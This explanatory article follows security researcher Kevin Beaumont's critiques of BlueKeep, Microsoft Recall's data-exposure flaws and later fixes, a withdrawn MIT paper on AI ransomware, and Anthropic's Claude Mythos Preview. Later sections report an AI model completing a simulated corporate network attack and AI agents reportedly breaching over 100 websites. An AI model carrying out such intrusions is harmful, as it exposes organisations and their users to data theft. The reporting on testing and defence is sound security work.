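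Hutchins thought the talk of a worm distracted from a more practical danger. He told SecurityWeek that most of the vulnerable machines were servers, and that an attacker who controls a server can often use ordinary administrative tools to put ransomware on every computer in the organisation. He said a worm would be "pointless and noisy" by comparison.

Later attacks support his view to some extent. The US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, as reproduced by GCVE, has included BlueKeep since November 2021 and marks it as known to be used in ransomware campaigns. In 2025, almost six years after Microsoft released its fix, the South Korean security company AhnLab reported that Kimsuky, a group linked to North Korea, had got into some systems through BlueKeep (Paganini, 2025, *Kimsuky APT exploited BlueKeep RDP flaw in attacks*).

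## Tests of Microsoft Recall and of claims about AI attacks

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a main feature of its new Copilot+ PCs. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds. Software on the computer then uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text in each screenshot and adds it to a database. Someone who half remembers a document can search for a word and find when the document was on the screen. In *Personal AI Assistants and Privacy*, Schneier quoted a report that Recall would record activity in apps, live meetings and websites.

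Cunningham listed Microsoft's assurances in an Ars Technica article, *Windows Recall demands an extraordinary level of trust that Microsoft hasn’t earned*. A Copilot+ PC has a neural processing unit, a chip for AI calculations, so it can process the screenshots itself instead of sending them to Microsoft. Windows normally encrypts the disk. Other users of the same PC were not supposed to see the screenshots, and the owner could exclude apps and, in most browsers, websites. But Recall did not hide passwords or medical information by default, and a PC with 256 GB of storage could keep three months of activity. According to Krebs on Security (2024), Microsoft said that attackers who broke into a Copilot+ PC could not copy the Recall data off it.

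### What Beaumont found

Before Copilot+ PCs shipped, Beaumont, who had by then left Microsoft, got Recall running on a computer without an NPU. He found that Recall stored the text from its screenshots as plain text in an ordinary database file in the user's folder. Several days of work took up about 90 KB. He automated the theft of his own database and built a website where he could upload and search it, but withheld the technical details to give Microsoft time to act.

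The disk encryption did not help, because it is meant to protect data on a stolen laptop. Once the owner logs in, Windows decrypts files for the programs the owner runs, including malicious ones.

The database also kept deleted material, including messages that the user or the messaging app had erased. Recall skipped private windows in Microsoft's Edge browser but not in Google's Chrome. In his Mastodon thread, Beaumont added that blocking a website worked only in Edge, and that Recall always recorded Firefox and Tor Browser, even in private mode. Microsoft called Recall optional, which he dismissed as wordplay because it was on by default.

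In one test, Beaumont used an off-the-shelf infostealer, which is malware that copies passwords, files and other data from a computer and sends them to a criminal. He ran it on a machine protected by Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product for businesses. Defender detected it but took more than ten minutes to respond automatically, and by then the infostealer had taken the Recall data. Beaumont did not name the infostealer, say how often he ran it or explain whether he had adapted it to look for Recall. The test shows that malware could steal Recall data before Defender responded, but not how often this would happen.

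Cunningham tested Recall himself on a small PC that Microsoft sells to developers, switching the feature on with a tool by a Windows enthusiast known as Albacore. He confirmed that the raw data was easy to find and read. From a second administrator account, he opened another user's folder by clicking through a single Windows warning. Each screenshot was an ordinary image file of 500 to 600 KB, larger than Beaumont's whole text database.

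Beaumont said that an attacker could read another user's database without administrator rights, but in his check Cunningham demonstrated access only with those rights. Cunningham also did not repeat the infostealer test. Both men used a preview version on unsupported hardware, and Microsoft had not told Cunningham by publication whether buyers would get the same version.

### An attacker who is already inside

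Some readers objected that anyone who can run programs on a victim's computer has already compromised it. Such an attacker can read the victim's files, record keystrokes and take screenshots without Recall.

Beaumont replied that infostealers are already on many people's computers. The criminals behind them have too many victims to study each one, so they collect passwords automatically and sell them in online marketplaces. Recall would let them collect a person's past activity in the same way. Willison (2024) similarly argued that malware could now target a single file full of valuable information.

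This answers much of the objection. Malware that takes its own screenshots captures only what happens after it arrives, and it cannot recover a message that the victim deleted last month. Recall could have supplied both the earlier activity and the deleted message. Krebs on Security reported another reason Recall would help intruders, from Patrick Gray, host of the Risky Business podcast. He said that intruders in an unfamiliar network first want to learn how someone does their job, and the screenshots would show them.

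Beaumont also predicted that thieves would collect customer data from the PCs of people who had only viewed it, and that the company holding the records would not notice. The prediction is unconfirmed and concerns a version of Recall that Microsoft never released to the general public.

### Microsoft's changes and the later tests

Within days, on 7 June, Microsoft made Recall opt-in and promised more encryption, according to Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024). It then removed the feature from the launch planned for 18 June and moved it to the Windows Insider testing programme, according to AleksandarK's *Microsoft Delays Controversial "Recall" Feature for Windows 11 24H2*. Beaumont had asked the company to "recall Recall" and rework it, which is roughly what happened, though he was one of many critics.

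Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) set out the new design that September:

- Recall encrypts the screenshots and the search index. Only code inside an enclave, a part of memory closed even to administrators and the Windows kernel, can use the keys.
- The user must sign in with Windows Hello, normally by face or fingerprint, to open the data. A PIN works as a fallback after set-up.
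- Access expires after a time, and Recall limits how quickly a program can make requests.
- A filter, on by default, tries to keep passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers out of the database.
- Users can remove Recall from Windows altogether.

Microsoft's security team had spent months attacking the design, and the company had also hired an outside firm it did not name. The attack from May would no longer work, because a thief who copied the database would get only encrypted data.

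Beaumont tested Recall again when it returned to Windows Insiders in April 2025. He complained that nobody had published research on it for almost a year and that news articles only repeated Microsoft's assurances. Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows* summarised his results. He found that security and the set-up process had improved, but apps still could not opt out of being recorded, and Recall still captured Signal chats and credit card numbers. He may also have found the decryption key, though this is unconfirmed.

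A fingerprint scan or PIN was enough to open the database, according to a news article that pelespirit reposted. A violent partner in the same house may need only the PIN, whereas a remote criminal would also need access to the machine. In 2024, Beaumont had passed on privacy specialists' worries about domestic abuse.

About two weeks later, on 25 April, Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) announced Recall's general availability on Copilot+ PCs, still labelled "preview". The filter remained unreliable. When The Register tested it that August, it failed "in many cases", according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers* (2025). It left out a bank account's number but saved the page showing the balance, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security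 Disaster*.

In April 2026 Alexander Hagenah, a Zurich-based researcher who had built a tool to extract data from the original Recall, published one for the new version. The tool needs no administrator rights and does not break the encryption. It waits until the user signs in with Windows Hello, then inserts itself into the program that displays the results. That program receives the screenshots and text already decrypted, and it lacks the protection Windows gives the enclave.

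The BL:UF reported that Beaumont had confirmed the technique himself and seen no alerts from antivirus or other security software. If so, the new attack set off fewer alerts than his 2024 infostealer, which Defender at least detected. But this is a second-hand account from a little-known outlet, and it gives no details of his test.

Microsoft replied that the tool did not bypass a security boundary and that the access was "consistent with intended protections and existing controls". Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* sided with the company, because Recall protected the data as promised until the user signed in. Hagenah himself called the enclave "rock solid".

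The dispute repeats the 2024 objection, but Recall's security has improved. A thief can no longer simply copy a readable file, and must have malware running when the owner opens Recall. However, Microsoft wrote in September 2024 that its time limits would restrict malware trying to "ride along" with a user's sign-in. Hagenah's tool rides along in this way, so the company's reply works better as a definition of a vulnerability than as reassurance to someone with an infected PC.

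Few people face this risk so far. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security red flags* (2026) put the share of Windows 11 PCs that can run Recall below 10 percent, and cited a January report that Microsoft was rethinking the feature. Huculak's *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (2026) reported that by October the company was also testing Project Pantheon, which saves only what the user selects. In early November, FinanzNachrichten's *Windows 11* (2026) reported that Microsoft apparently planned to release Recall more widely after some changes.

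### The MIT Sloan paper

Recall is evidence that an AI product can create new risks for its users, but it doesn't show how often criminals use AI themselves. In an April 2025 working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, researchers from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security attributed 80.83 percent of about 2,800 ransomware incidents to attackers using AI.

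The figure classifies incidents by attacker. Once the researchers had labelled a group as an AI user, they counted its attacks towards the total, whether or not anyone had found that AI was used in a particular break-in. A gang that used a chatbot only to translate its ransom notes could therefore have added hundreds of "AI" attacks. The two decimal places reflect the counting and don't measure how reliable the labels were.

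In the autumn of 2025, Beaumont, who follows many ransomware groups, objected that the paper gave no evidence for its claim that almost all the major ones used AI. The paper even included Emotet, malware that had been defunct for years. Marcus Hutchins, who had analysed the BlueKeep crash data for Beaumont, ridiculed the methods. The critics also argued that the paper cited sources that did not support its claims and did not disclose advisory ties between its MIT side and Safe Security, which sells products for managing cyber risk.

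The missing evidence is the most serious problem, because readers cannot check the result without evidence for the labels. An undisclosed tie is a reason to check a result but does not make it wrong, and one outdated example need not invalidate a paper. The true share is not necessarily close to zero, since criminals who use AI to write a convincing email or repair some code may leave no trace of it. Beaumont's knowledge of the groups is a good reason to reject the 80.83 percent figure, but he published no count of his own to replace it.

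MIT Sloan took the paper down in early November 2025 and posted a notice that it would be updated. Michael Siegel, one of the MIT researchers, told The Register that they were working on a new version. He maintained that the use of AI in ransomware attacks was growing and that someone should find a way to measure it, but the paper had already given a figure for it. It is unconfirmed whether a revised version appeared.

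Beaumont made the paper the first case in a series he called "CyberSlop", after the slang word for worthless AI-generated material. He used the term for trusted institutions that make baseless claims about AI threats and profit from them. The withdrawal supports his charge in this case. But because he chose the examples himself, they cannot show how common the practice is, and real AI attacks can occur even if some claims about them are exaggerated.

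Beaumont said that real incidents in late 2025 still began with stolen credentials and unpatched devices. This matched what he had seen for years, from the Exchange servers of 2021 to the infostealers he had tested against Recall. He worried that talk of AI attacks would draw money and attention away from those weaknesses.

### Mythos and the flaws it found

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic also launched Project Glasswing to use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

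Beaumont was unimpressed, and in posts that appear to date from that month he passed on an argument from "MWT", apparently Hutchins, who is known online as MalwareTech. The leading example in Anthropic's research was a flaw in BSD, a family of operating systems. Finding it had cost $20,000, and Anthropic had only managed to crash the system. MWT argued that more than 99 percent of flaws of that type never let an attacker run code. Beaumont commented that spending $20,000 of investors' money on a crash "isn't the end of the world".

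He then suggested checking whether any of the flaws in open-source software turned out to be important. He expected national cyber security centres and CISA to be telling organisations to patch if any were, but he saw "a whole heap of nothing".

Others shared his doubts. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* pointed out that the claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on 198 manual reviews, and questioned how many of the flaws an attacker could use.

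The silence Beaumont noticed was weak evidence so soon after the announcement, because Anthropic was reporting the flaws privately and agencies have little to tell the public until a software maker has a patch ready. Officials were not entirely silent, either. That April, Richard Horne, head of Britain's NCSC, said that frontier AI was "rapidly enabling discovery and exploitation of existing vulnerabilities at scale", according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a net positive for UK cyber security*.

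Anthropic partly answered Beaumont's question six weeks after the launch, when it reported 23,019 flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to Risky Business' *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*. It judged or suspected that 6,202 of them, about 27 percent, were of high or critical severity. Reviewers had confirmed more than 1,500 of these serious flaws, and almost 100 had patches. With so many confirmed flaws, one expensive crash was a poor guide to what the model could do.

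Fixing them was slower, and at that point well over 1,000 of the confirmed serious flaws still had no patch. This gives Beaumont's criticism some support, since finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed. It also complicates his position, because if unpatched devices are one of the main ways attackers get in, a system that finds flaws faster than people can fix them would help attackers who have a similar one.

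### AI in attacks during 2026

Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had Mythos Preview attempt a simulated attack on a company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. *The 'Mythos Moment'*, by profserious, reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A simulation is easier to arrange than a real break-in, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only helps attackers write better emails.

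In *Cybersecurity after Mythos*, mtslive relayed Zack Korman's view that most incidents are still ordinary, and that a fake shared document is more likely to fool someone than anything more advanced. While the press was discussing Mythos, attackers used stolen credentials to put a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud into public software packages from the German company SAP. The worm collected more credentials from people who installed the packages and used those credentials to spread to other packages. Beaumont's description from the previous year fits this attack well.

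Reports of attacks by AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little supervision, became more specific in the autumn. The weakest report, which resembles the claims Beaumont had mocked, came from David Kennedy, a security specialist. He described an attack in which AI agents got past two-factor authentication, stole a company's data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes. IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026) reported his account but called the incident unverified.

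A case from October is more serious evidence. A Chinese-speaking hacker reportedly used autonomous AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) put the cost at $50. If the report is right, one person did work that would once have needed a team or a lot of time.

Such a campaign can be consistent with Beaumont's account of how incidents begin. Agents can try stolen passwords and search for unpatched software just as people do, but faster and on more targets at once. His advice to fix those weaknesses first would still be sound, and Horne likewise expected AI to expose organisations that had neglected the fundamentals. But AI can still help attackers substantially, even when they get in by familiar methods. An organisation that used to take a month to install a patch, and avoided attack because few criminals had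 time to look, has less reason to expect to avoid one when looking takes almost no effort.
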